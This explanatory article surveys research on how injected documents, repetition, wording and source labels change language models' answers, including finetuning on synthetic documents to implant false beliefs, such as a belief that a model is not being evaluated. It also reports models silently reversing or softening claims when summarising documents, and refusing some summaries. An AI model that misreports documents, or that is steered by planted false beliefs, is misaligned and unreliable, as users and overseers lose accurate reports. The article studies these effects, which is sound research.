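# How injected documents change what a language model says, and what repetition and conflicting framings do

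## What does it mean for a document to change a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by predicting text, one small piece at a time. Its answer depends on the text it has received, so a person can try to change the answer by supplying a document. The document can go in the prompt with the question. It can also go in the text developers use to train the model, where it can affect later answers without being in the prompt.

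Both routes serve ordinary purposes, such as telling a model about events after its training ended. They can also work for false claims. A forged web page can reach a model through a search engine, and safety researchers sometimes want a model to act on an invented fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions the claim that the model is not being evaluated.

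### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and predicts again from the longer text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

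A model answers a question in the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the word "Charles" has a high probability because the training text contains many questions followed immediately by their answers. After "Charles", "Darwin" becomes likely for the same reason.

Each prediction depends on the context and the weights. The context is all the text the model receives when it answers: instructions, documents, the question, and the words it has already produced. The weights are the numbers inside the network that turn a context into probabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Developers set the weights by pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for that model) and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Through this process,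 the weights come to reflect facts in the text. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can answer from its weights alone, with no document in the prompt.

### Changing the context and changing the weights

A document in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the old answer comes back if the user opens a new conversation without the document. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates adding documents by having a search component find relevant ones, on the web or in a database, and place them in the prompt before the model answers. In their survey of the field, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out that disagreement between documents and parametric knowledge is unavoidable in such a set-up because the weights never change.

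Finetuning trains an already trained model further on a chosen set of texts. It can use the same predict-and-adjust procedure as pretraining, on far less text, and its effect lasts when the texts are not in the prompt. It also takes more resources than editing a prompt and can damage the model's other abilities.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, they might train two thin grids, U with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and V with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The product UV has the same shape as W, and the model computes with W + UV. Together, U and V hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million in W. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used LoRA for synthetic document finetuning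 (SDF), which means training a model on many model-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true.

The two routes can also be combined. SDF needs a new training run for each new set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a marked slot at the start of the prompt. They then put a new fact in the slot and tested whether the model would treat it as its own knowledge. In this design, the model learns a general habit during training and gets the particular claim from the prompt.

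### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Xu and colleagues sort knowledge conflicts by where the disagreement occurs. Suppose a model's pretraining text gave 1931 as the year an imaginary Marrowby Bridge opened. If the prompt contains only the question of when the bridge opened, the model answers 1931.

- **Context-memory conflict.** A user pastes in a tourist leaflet that gives 1938. The context now disagrees with the parametric knowledge.
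- **Inter-context conflict.** A search places two documents in the prompt, the leaflet with 1938 and a council record with 1931. They disagree with each other, and would do so even if the bridge had never appeared in the training text.
- **Intra-memory conflict.** The pretraining text itself contained both years, on different pages, and there is no document in the prompt. To "When did the Marrowby Bridge open?" the model answers 1931. To "In what year did traffic first cross the Marrowby Bridge?" it answers 1938.

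Context-memory conflict has had the most attention. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict, which is conflict within the model's weights. Intra-memory conflict is also the hardest kind to identify, because a model that picks its words at random can give two different answers to the same question. Xu and colleagues list that randomness among the causes of intra-memory conflict, alongside inconsistent training text.

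A context-memory conflict requires that the model already had an answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, therefore first asked their 31 models each question without any contradicting statement. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, all open-weight, could not name any of the book authors in the test. When those models later repeated a false author from the prompt, they had no earlier answer for the statement to override. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, wrote conflicting documents about fictional people, buildings and products so that parametric knowledge could not affect which document a model followed.

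A model is sometimes right to follow a document over its training. Fouilhé and colleagues use the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained on older text should change its answer when a prompt reports that result. It should still reject a planted falsehood, though the two prompts may look much alike.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that such conflicts are rare in documents that a search actually returns, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their importance. Most of the controlled experiments create conflicts on purpose, so they can show what a model does with a conflict but are a poor guide to how many users will encounter one.

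### Repetition, agreement and contradiction

Suppose 1938 appears more than once in the Marrowby documents. If someone pastes the same leaflet into the prompt twice, that is verbatim repetition, and the second copy adds no information. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this in its simplest form by placing one, two, four or eight copies of a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" before the question.

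Varied repetition restates the claim in different words or framings. A document's framing is how it presents a claim, including its genre, source and tone, and whether it asserts, doubts or denies the claim. For example, a school worksheet, a travel blog and a quiz card all give 1938. All three may still derive from the same leaflet, in which case they add no evidence for 1938.

Agreement among independent sources is better evidence than agreement among copies, because independent sources are unlikely to share a mistake. A newspaper report by someone who attended the ribbon-cutting would support the leaflet. But a model receives only text, which often doesn't show who copied from whom.

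Schuster and colleagues designed a comparison that helps separate the effect of repeated text from the effect of additional sources. Their documents were small tables of facts. One table was attributed to a government agency, and a rival table with a different value was attributed to social media accounts. The rival table appeared twice under the same account, twice under two different accounts, or once with both accounts named in its heading. If two copies from one account move the answer about as far as two copies from two accounts, while a single table with two names hardly moves it, then the shift comes from the extra text rather than the number of sources. Even the two accounts aren't really independent sources, because their tables are identical.

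A document can also contradict the leaflet with or without offering another answer. The council record gives a different year, while a note that reads "the bridge did not open in 1938" gives no alternative and still contains the wrong year. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a denial makes the model less likely to answer 1938, both when the note is in the prompt and when it is in the training data.

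### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is to ask the question many times and count the answers. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can read the probabilities directly. Call 1931 answer A and 1938 answer B, and write p(A) and p(B) for the probabilities that the model assigns to them as the continuation of the prompt. The two do not add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to every other continuation. Schuster and colleagues therefore normalise them:

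P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The odds of A against B are P(A) / (1 − P(A)), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Log-odds of zero mean that the two answers are equally likely; a positive value favours A. Since the normalising sum cancels, the log-odds equal ln p(A) − ln p(B), the gap between log-probabilities that Fouilhé and colleagues track from layer to layer inside their models (they subtract in the opposite order, so that a positive value favours the document). With invented figures for the bridge:

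| Prompt | p(A), 1931 | p(B), 1938 | P(A) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Leaflet and question | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.30 | −0.85 |

The leaflet lowers P(A) by 0.50 and shifts the log-odds by −2.23 (from the unrounded values). The odds for 1931 fall from 4:1 to 3:7, a factor of about nine.

Probabilities are easier to read than log-odds, but the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Had the model started at P(A) = 0.99, the same shift of −2.23 would have left it at 0.91, and an equally influential leaflet would have seemed to do very little. Log-odds are therefore better for comparing a document's effect across questions on which a model starts out more or less certain. Schuster and colleagues still use the difference in P(A). Their "source preference" is P(A) when the conflicting tables carry source names,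 minus P(A) for the same tables without names, which isolates the effect of the names.

Normalising hides how often the model gives neither answer. If a document cut p(A) to 0.04 and p(B) to 0.01, P(A) would still be 0.80, although the model would nearly always output something else. Fouilhé and colleagues compared scores based on probabilities with scores based on the text their models produced. The correlation was about 0.98 for the memorised answer. It was lower for the answer from the prompt, at about 0.73, mainly because the models sometimes produced a third answer.

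The result also applies only to the exact prompt tested. Schuster and colleagues presented every pair of tables in both orders, because some models favour an option for its position. Wording can matter far more than order. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-14B prompts that stated a false capital. The model favoured the memorised capital in 0 per cent of cases in a question-and-answer format, and in 95 per cent when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of {country} is". A shift in log-odds measures the document's effect only if the rest of the prompt stays fixed.

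### From a stated answer to a belief

A stated answer is what the model outputs in response to a question, whatever the reason for that output. If the model outputs "1938" with the leaflet in the prompt, it may only be reporting the leaflet's contents. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, when an unmodified Qwen3-8B gave an answer that matched a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. They counted such responses as failures to implant the fact.

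The answer can also leave out a conflict that appears in the model's reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compared that reasoning with the justification given to the user. Google's Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict between the document and their parametric knowledge much more often in the reasoning than in the justification. Sometimes a model flagged the conflict and still gave the document's answer. Models can also be inconsistent about their own answers. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Alpaca-30B, an early open model, was asked whether answers it had just given were correct and confirmed only half of them.

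Researchers in this area mostly use "belief" to mean consistent behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger say that a model "believes" a fact when it behaves as if it does. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that anyone could look up. Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to cover both behaviour and whether the model's internal activity resembles its activity on true statements.

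A model that believed the leaflet, in the behavioural sense, would answer 1938 even without the leaflet in its prompt. It would also infer that the bridge was 12 years old in 1950 and stick with 1938 when a user objected.

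## When documents in the prompt contradict what the model learned, which prevails?

In some experiments, models keep the answers they learned in training even when a document contradicts them, while in others they follow the document almost every time. The researchers used different models, made their documents in different ways and gave different instructions, and each of these choices affects the result.

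### Three results that seem to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. In a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, they changed only "Germany" to "Taiwan", then asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The model in their example still answered "Germany".

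Their main model was T5, a language model from Google, which they finetuned to answer questions from a passage. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly with the unaltered passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. A T5 model finetuned on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time. One finetuned on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so up to 75 per cent of the time. The ratio M leaves out the many replies that matched neither answer. If 20 per cent of replies gave the original answer, 50 per cent gave the substitute and 30 per cent gave something else, M would be 0.29.

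*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models in the study by Longpre and colleagues kept the learned answer about 47 per cent of the time. This average hides how much the results differed between the two training sets, which Longpre and colleagues report separately. The models also gave the original answer most often on questions they had seen during finetuning, so they had been trained on many of the answers that the altered passages contradicted.

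Swapping a name in a passage leaves clues to the original answer. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the sentence may still mention the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models were ignoring such passages because the passages made no sense, so they had ChatGPT write a new one from scratch for each false answer.

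First, they asked each of eight models a question without any document and had it write background text supporting its answer. They then chose a rival answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they gave each model its own background text as a document and discarded the questions on which its answer changed (0.7 to 16.6 per cent of cases).

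When given name-swapped passages, the models tended to keep their own answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. When given passages that ChatGPT wrote from scratch, they usually switched to the passage's answer; Jeripity Venkata puts the rate at about 96 per cent. When the prompt contained passages supporting each answer, the models tended to return to their own. Xie and colleagues compared both kinds of passage within one study, so their results are better evidence that the writing matters than any comparison between papers.

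Switching to the document's answer was sometimes right, however. Xie and colleagues also kept questions that a model had answered wrongly on its own, and GPT-4 was wrong on 48.7 per cent of the questions in one of their two sets. In one example, a model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. A high rate of following the document therefore includes some answers that the document corrected, along with those it made wrong.

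The third result, on the number of passages, comes from *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022). The paper tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that processes each retrieved passage separately and combines them when it produces an answer. The system's memorisation ratio stayed below 3.6 per cent on Natural Questions and below 8.5 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

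Those figures apply to a system that was also trained with multiple passages. It had learned that the passages usually contained the answer, and it relied more on memory when the search found the answer less reliably. Another system given similar passages relied on memory far more, so the low ratios reflect the system's design and training as well as the amount of text in the prompt.

### The three-regimes framework

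Jeripity Venkata argues that studies like these seem to conflict because they put models in three different situations. In single-source updating, the prompt contains one document and a question, and the quality of the document should decide the outcome. In competitive integration, the document competes with the model's own answer, for instance because the model has just given it, and the model should keep that answer more often when it knows the fact well. In task-appropriate selection, the instructions tell the model which source to use, and they should override everything else.

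The test used 450 questions from PopQA, a set built from facts in the Wikidata database. Jeripity Venkata paired each question with a one-sentence false claim, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (Gus Trikonis directed the film). The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the false answer. The last two columns come from a separate run on 100 of the questions.

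| Model | Claim, then question | Claim after the model has answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

Instructions had the largest effect by far. With the same false sentence in the prompt, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer every time under one instruction and 6 per cent of the time under the other. The model could still give the learned answer on request, so the document had not erased it.

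Having already answered also made most models less likely to switch. DeepSeek V3's figure is low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of its replies. Without those replies, it followed the claim in roughly 72 per cent of cases. But some of the drop between the two columns could come from the warning "New source disagrees", which appeared only in the second column's prompt.

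Once a model had answered, the subject's popularity affected how often it switched its answer. Jeripity Venkata measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Llama 4 Maverick switched for 84.6 per cent of the least-viewed subjects and 53.8 per cent of the most-viewed. GPT-5.5 switched for 94.6 and 71.0 per cent, while Gemini's rate barely changed. In a regression on the log-odds of switching, Llama's coefficient was −0.445 per unit of log page views. If the logarithms are natural, a hundredfold increase in views would divide the odds of switching by about eight.

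The framework is a useful way to sort experiments, but it doesn't settle the original disagreement. Jeripity Venkata places both Longpre's and Xie's single-passage tests in the same regime and explains the gap by the coherence of the passages, which is the explanation that Xie and colleagues had already proposed and tested. The new experiment never varied coherence. Every claim was a plain sentence, and three of the five models still followed it more than 97 per cent of the time, so an elaborate passage isn't necessary. (A plain sentence also has no leftover clues to the right answer, which fits the idea that incoherence was the problem in the name-swapping tests.)

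Jeripity Venkata also claims that the framework resolves the contradiction between the finding that models follow a single document and the finding that they favour their own answer when they see both sides. Jeripity Venkata attributes these findings to two papers, but the reference for one of them leads to Xie and colleagues, who reported both. The explanation of Chen's result, that a large number of passages overwhelms the learned answer, went untested.

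### Well-known facts and changeable facts

According to the framework, how well a model knows a fact should matter little when the prompt contains only a claim and a question. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception in Jeripity Venkata's own test, and Fouilhé and colleagues found many more among 31 open-weight models. They put a false capital before the question in 47,299 prompts and estimated how common each country's name is in ordinary text. Seventeen of the models gave the memorised capital clearly more often for countries with more common names.

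The effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, so frequency no longer matters. Alternatively, their estimate of frequency may not match the text Qwen3 was trained on, which Alibaba has not released.

Larger models generally kept the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.53 across all six kinds of fact in the study. Longpre and colleagues had found the same trend in T5 models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. This is partly because the small models didn't know many of the answers.

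The same problem affects estimates of popularity's effect. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low memorisation ratio can mean either that a model readily gives up its answer or that it never learned the answer. With no document, Jeripity Venkata's five models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly. When the prompt included Llama's earlier answer, it switched on 83.0 per cent of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6 per cent of those it had got right. The regression on popularity didn't control for whether a model had learned the answer, so it can't show how much popularity matters among facts that a model has learned.

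Augenstein's group built DynamicQA, a set of questions about facts that are static, change over time, or are disputed. A contradicting document shifted the models' output more on static facts than on changeable ones, and a fact's changeability predicted resistance better than its popularity did. One might expect changeable facts to be the easiest to update, since the training text already contains several answers. Their resistance is a problem for retrieval-augmented generation, which people often use to supply facts that have changed since training.

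Jeripity Venkata tried to repeat the finding on PopQA, using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry to measure changeability. The number of edits was not predictive, while popularity remained a strong predictor. But PopQA mostly covers stable facts, such as who directed a film, and edits to an entry may be unrelated to the fact in question. The two results are compatible if changeability matters only for facts that do change.

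### The document and the task

Fouilhé and colleagues tested coherence more directly by replacing the one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. This made all 31 models more likely to give the document's answer, by a median of 19 percentage points and a maximum of 57.

A longer prompt might have had the same effect whatever it contained. A control experiment tested this by keeping the one-sentence claim and inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells before the question. In Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, this raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 29 to 93 per cent, but in the two smallest Pythia models it made the claim less influential. Results in other families were mixed, and in one Ministral model the share fell by 38.8 percentage points. Unrelated prose can therefore have a similar effect to coherent support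 in the larger Pythia models, but not reliably elsewhere.

The claim may also be absurd. Jeripity Venkata's program picked false answers at random, and one resulting claim was that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of Rand Paul, a living US senator. Llama rejected some such claims, although most of the claims it rejected concerned facts it knew. When an experimenter picks false answers at random, the model's rejections will therefore sometimes reflect how absurd the answers are.

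Models respond somewhat differently to documents from a real search than to invented ones. Augenstein's group collected real web pages about disputed claims and found that models made more use of fact-checking articles, perhaps because these are assertive and direct. Models also made more use of pages whose wording resembled the question, and used long pages less faithfully. They resisted the documents less often than in artificial tests. Some laboratory studies that found low rates of document-following may therefore exaggerate how often models ignore search results.

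What the task asks for can outweigh all of this, as the table showed, but an instruction doesn't always work. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment by other researchers in which GPT-5.2 faced questions it should have answered from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when the prompt included a plausible document with a different answer. GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's own test, where the prompt warned that the document might contain errors, but DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer 71 per cent of the time despite the same warning.

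### Copying from the prompt and recalling from the weights

A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its own values to those numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward blocks work on the numbers at a single token, and researchers have often treated them as the place where a model stores facts.

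Consider the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A rough account of what happens next has four steps:

1. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks add information associated with "Poland", including the fact that its capital is Warsaw.
2. Later attention heads carry some of that information to the final token, which raises the probability of "Warsaw".
3. Other heads pick out "London" in the first sentence and copy it to the final token, which raises the probability of "London".
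4. The contributions add up in the same list of numbers, and the answer with the larger total becomes more likely.

Fouilhé and colleagues looked for where in the network a model starts to favor one answer over the other. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts each layer's output into word predictions as if that layer were the last. In every model family, a decisive gap between the two answers appeared only in the second half of the layers. This shows where the preference becomes readable, but not which components produce it.

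Other researchers have tried to find those components. Jeripity Venkata cites 2024 work by Jin and colleagues, who called some attention heads "memory heads" because they mainly help with recall, and others "context heads" because they mainly pass on information from the prompt. If heads had fixed roles, switching off the context heads would be a simple way to make a model ignore false documents.

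A head's role isn't fixed. As Fouilhé and colleagues recount, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a slight change in the degree of conflict could switch a head from promoting memory to promoting context, or the reverse. The effect of altering several heads together also wasn't the sum of their individual effects. So a label that researchers give a head on one set of prompts may be wrong on another, and no single head explains the outcome in general.

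In Pythia-2.8B, a false claim prevailed in 40.7 per cent of cases when it came immediately before the question, and in 92.5 per cent when the plant-cell prose separated the two. Simple copying does not explain this effect of position either, because if copying heads favoured the most recent text, the claim should be most influential immediately before the question.

The explanation of how models recall what they learned is also incomplete. Augenstein's group found that they could remove most of the feed-forward neurons they examined without changing a model's predictions much. She suggests that attention weights may hold more knowledge than researchers had assumed. Her group also compared many ways of controlling how models use documents, from rewording the prompt to intervening inside the network, and none was best overall.

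### How the claim is worded

The wording of a claim can change its effect even when the content stays the same. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, sorted ways of expressing a belief into 17 types (19 in another version of the paper). The types vary in grammatical form, source of information, degree of certainty and tone.

For the version with 19 types, Du and colleagues took 3,462 facts, gave each a false alternative, and used templates to express that alternative in each of the 19 types, making 65,778 claims. After each claim they asked two yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" A model counted as following the claim only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second, so a model that answered "no" to everything didn't count. They also dropped any fact that a model couldn't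 get right without the claim, so that a model that never knew the answer wouldn't be counted as giving it up.

Their measure is the context-following rate, which is one minus the memorisation ratio. They ranked the types within each of 16 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, and checked whether the average ranks differed from those of a random shuffle. Ten types stood out:

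| Way of expressing the claim | Example | Effect compared with chance ranking |
|---|---|---|
| As if to a child | "Do you know where the French king lives? That's right, in London!" | Models follow it more |
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | More |
| Formal language | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London." | More |
| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | More |
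| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France." | More |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept the truth that London is the capital of France!" | More |
| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France." | Less |
| Report of someone's belief | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Less |
| Low certainty | "The capital of France might be London." | Less |
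| Rhetorical question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Less |

Some of these results are what we would expect from a competent reader. A person who reports a brother's belief hasn't claimed that it is true, so the model has little reason to adopt it. But a supposition doesn't claim anything either, and models followed suppositions more than most other types. They may have been answering within the hypothetical, in which case a yes to "Is London the capital of France?" doesn't mean that the wording persuaded them. Expressions of strong certainty, such as "definitely", did not stand out.

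The ranking shows which wordings work better across models, not how much better. Models also differed widely. Bigger models generally followed false claims less, as did most models given instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to respond to requests. Qwen3-8B was an exception. Its instruction-tuned version followed claims 18.1 per cent more than the version without that training. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that this training made Qwen3 models rely less on memory on average, while it made the Ministral Instruct models rely on memory more.

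Changing "is London" to "is not London" hardly affected how often London beat the true capital in the smallest Pythia model, but it reduced London's share by 42 percentage points in Pythia-12B. Small models may respond to the presence of the name, while larger ones take more account of the "not".

### When a model silently corrects the document

Besides adopting a document's false claims, a model can make the opposite mistake of misreporting the document when the user wants to know what it contains. If someone asks for a summary of a leaflet with a wrong date, the summary should include the wrong date, perhaps with a note that it is wrong. If the model just substitutes the right date, the summary misrepresents the leaflet.

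*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes a test of a related problem in short exchanges. A user states a belief, and the model has to acknowledge that the user holds it. The 10 open-weight models tested were often less accurate when the belief was false. Accuracy was 50 points lower for false beliefs than for true ones when the statement began "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher when it began "I seriously doubt". Many responses checked whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it, and telling the models not to do this raised accuracy.

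Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied the problem in summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large research study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one contained a claim the model would agree with and the other a conflicting claim. They asked for summaries, and another language model judged whether each one reported the claim as written. A summary with a separate, open disclaimer also counted as faithful. Their main measure is the faithfulness gap:

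gap = faithful share for agreeing documents − faithful share for conflicting documents

All 22 models and training checkpoints had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, and reported 66.7 per cent of the conflicting claims faithfully. The same model had followed 99.1 per cent of Jeripity Venkata's false sentences when it only had to answer a question. This is probably in large part because Jeripity Venkata's sentences were often about who directed an obscure film, while many of Zahraei's claims were misinformation about health or science, or expressed social prejudice. The gap was close to zero on political and historical questions with no settled answer.

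A user would notice some of these failures, such as refusals. On safety-related documents, Claude refused to write a summary in 46.6 per cent of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3 per cent. A 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9 per cent.

The Tulu developers released copies of that model from successive stages of its training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the reversals appeared. After finetuning on example answers, the model was faithful on 90.9 per cent of the conflicting safety documents. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. After that stage, faithfulness had fallen to 36.3 per cent and silent reversals had risen from 6.2 to 46.9 per cent.

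To find the cause, the researchers trained their own 8-billion-parameter models with and without the safety examples. Leaving these out improved faithfulness on safety-related documents by 7.5 points after preference training. It slightly reduced faithfulness on documents with factual or mathematical errors, so the overall gap hardly changed (21.8 points with the examples, 20.2 without). Safety training and ordinary reliance on learned facts each explain part of the problem. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries were the preferred answers, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

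Asking a model to reason first didn't reliably help, and it widened the gap for Llama 3.1 70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points. An instruction to be faithful helped most models but made 5 of 15 worse. Without it, Gemma 3 12B often reported false claims with a disclaimer. The instruction banned added opinion or judgement, which ruled out the disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on one group of documents fell by 26.3 points.

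The reversals may depend on the formal style of the test documents. Zahraei and colleagues also asked seven models to summarise 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. With a direct request, the models were unfaithful in 37.2 to 45.7 per cent of cases, but they reversed a claim only twice in 4,592 responses. Far more often they softened the claim, for instance by writing that the post "alleges" something it had stated as fact.

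## When documents in the prompt disagree, does the repeated claim win?

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which web searches returned contradictory pages for 25 per cent of factual questions, even when the question was clear. If the model never learned the answer, it has only those pages to go on, so how often each answer appears matters a great deal. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, all 13 open-weight models favoured a claim that appeared twice over a rival that appeared once, even when both copies came from one social media account and the rival came from a government agency.

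### Measuring a source's influence

Schuster and colleagues changed one value at a time in tables of facts about 373 fictional entities, which gave 7,440 pairs of tables that disagree on a single fact. When the tables had no source names, the models chose the altered value between 48.7 and 53.6 per cent of the time, so neither version was more plausible on its own.

They also made up the sources, so that no real newspaper's reputation could affect the result. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

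One pair of tables describes Sarah Kim, a small business owner. One table gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986, the other as 14 August 1987, and every other entry is the same. The prompt asks for her date of birth and offers the two dates as options A and B. The researchers then read off the probability of each letter. In symbols, with C for the prompt without source names and C′ for the one with them, the source preference is

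SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Suppose that the 1986 table comes from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the 1987 table from a social media account. With invented figures:

| Position of the 1986 table | P(1986) without names | P(1986) with names | SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.82 | +0.22 |

The average is +0.26, or 26 percentage points in favour of the registry. This model tends to favour whichever table comes second, but it does so with and without names, so the subtraction keeps this tendency from being counted as a preference for the registry.

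A strong position bias can still hide part of a model's source preference, because a probability close to 0 or 1 has little room to move. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (rank correlation −0.4), so the true preferences may be stronger than the measured ones.

### Which sources prevail

All 13 models favoured a value with a named source over one labelled "No source available". When both tables named a source, 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. This ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instruction or replaced the letters A and B with numbers.

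Models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and accounts with many followers. The researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID to test whether any large number would have this effect, and the preference disappeared. A source's academic title, age or gender made only a small difference.

Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably show how it will behave in this test. Schuster and colleagues asked models direct questions, such as "Who do you consider more trustworthy?", about 15 contrasts between sources, which gave 195 combinations of contrast and model. In 139 of them, the model favoured the same source in its replies as in its behaviour, and more strongly. In 38, it significantly favoured the other source in its replies.

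Models also favour reputable sources when the documents are ordinary prose. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a piece of fan fiction mentions $9.5 billion. Each document had a web address, and the prompt told the model being tested to discard less trustworthy sources.

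GPT-4o failed to give the reliable source's figure in 10.2 to 33.8 per cent of cases, depending on which two sites conflicted. For Llama 3.3 70B the range was 18.2 to 45.8 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, failed in only 1.3 to 7.2 per cent. Schuster's models had to answer at once with a single letter, so a model that reasons first might also handle repetition better, but neither experiment tested this.

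### Repeated text or more sources?

According to Schuster and colleagues, earlier work by Xie's group and others found that models tend to side with the majority of documents. More documents usually means more text, so Schuster's group compared the three arrangements of tables described earlier. Each arrangement sets the social media value against one government table. The last column gives the average change in source preference, in percentage points, compared with a single social media table from one account.

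| Support for the social media value | Copies of the table | Accounts named | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two accounts in the heading of one table | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |
| One account, the same table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |

A second copy of the table from the same account shifted the models' preference almost as much as a second copy from a different account. Adding a second account without another table had little effect, and models still favoured the government's value.

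When the table with the social media value appeared twice, all 13 models switched to that value. Two copies with no source also mostly beat a single table with a named source. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither side had a source, so the source names still had some influence.

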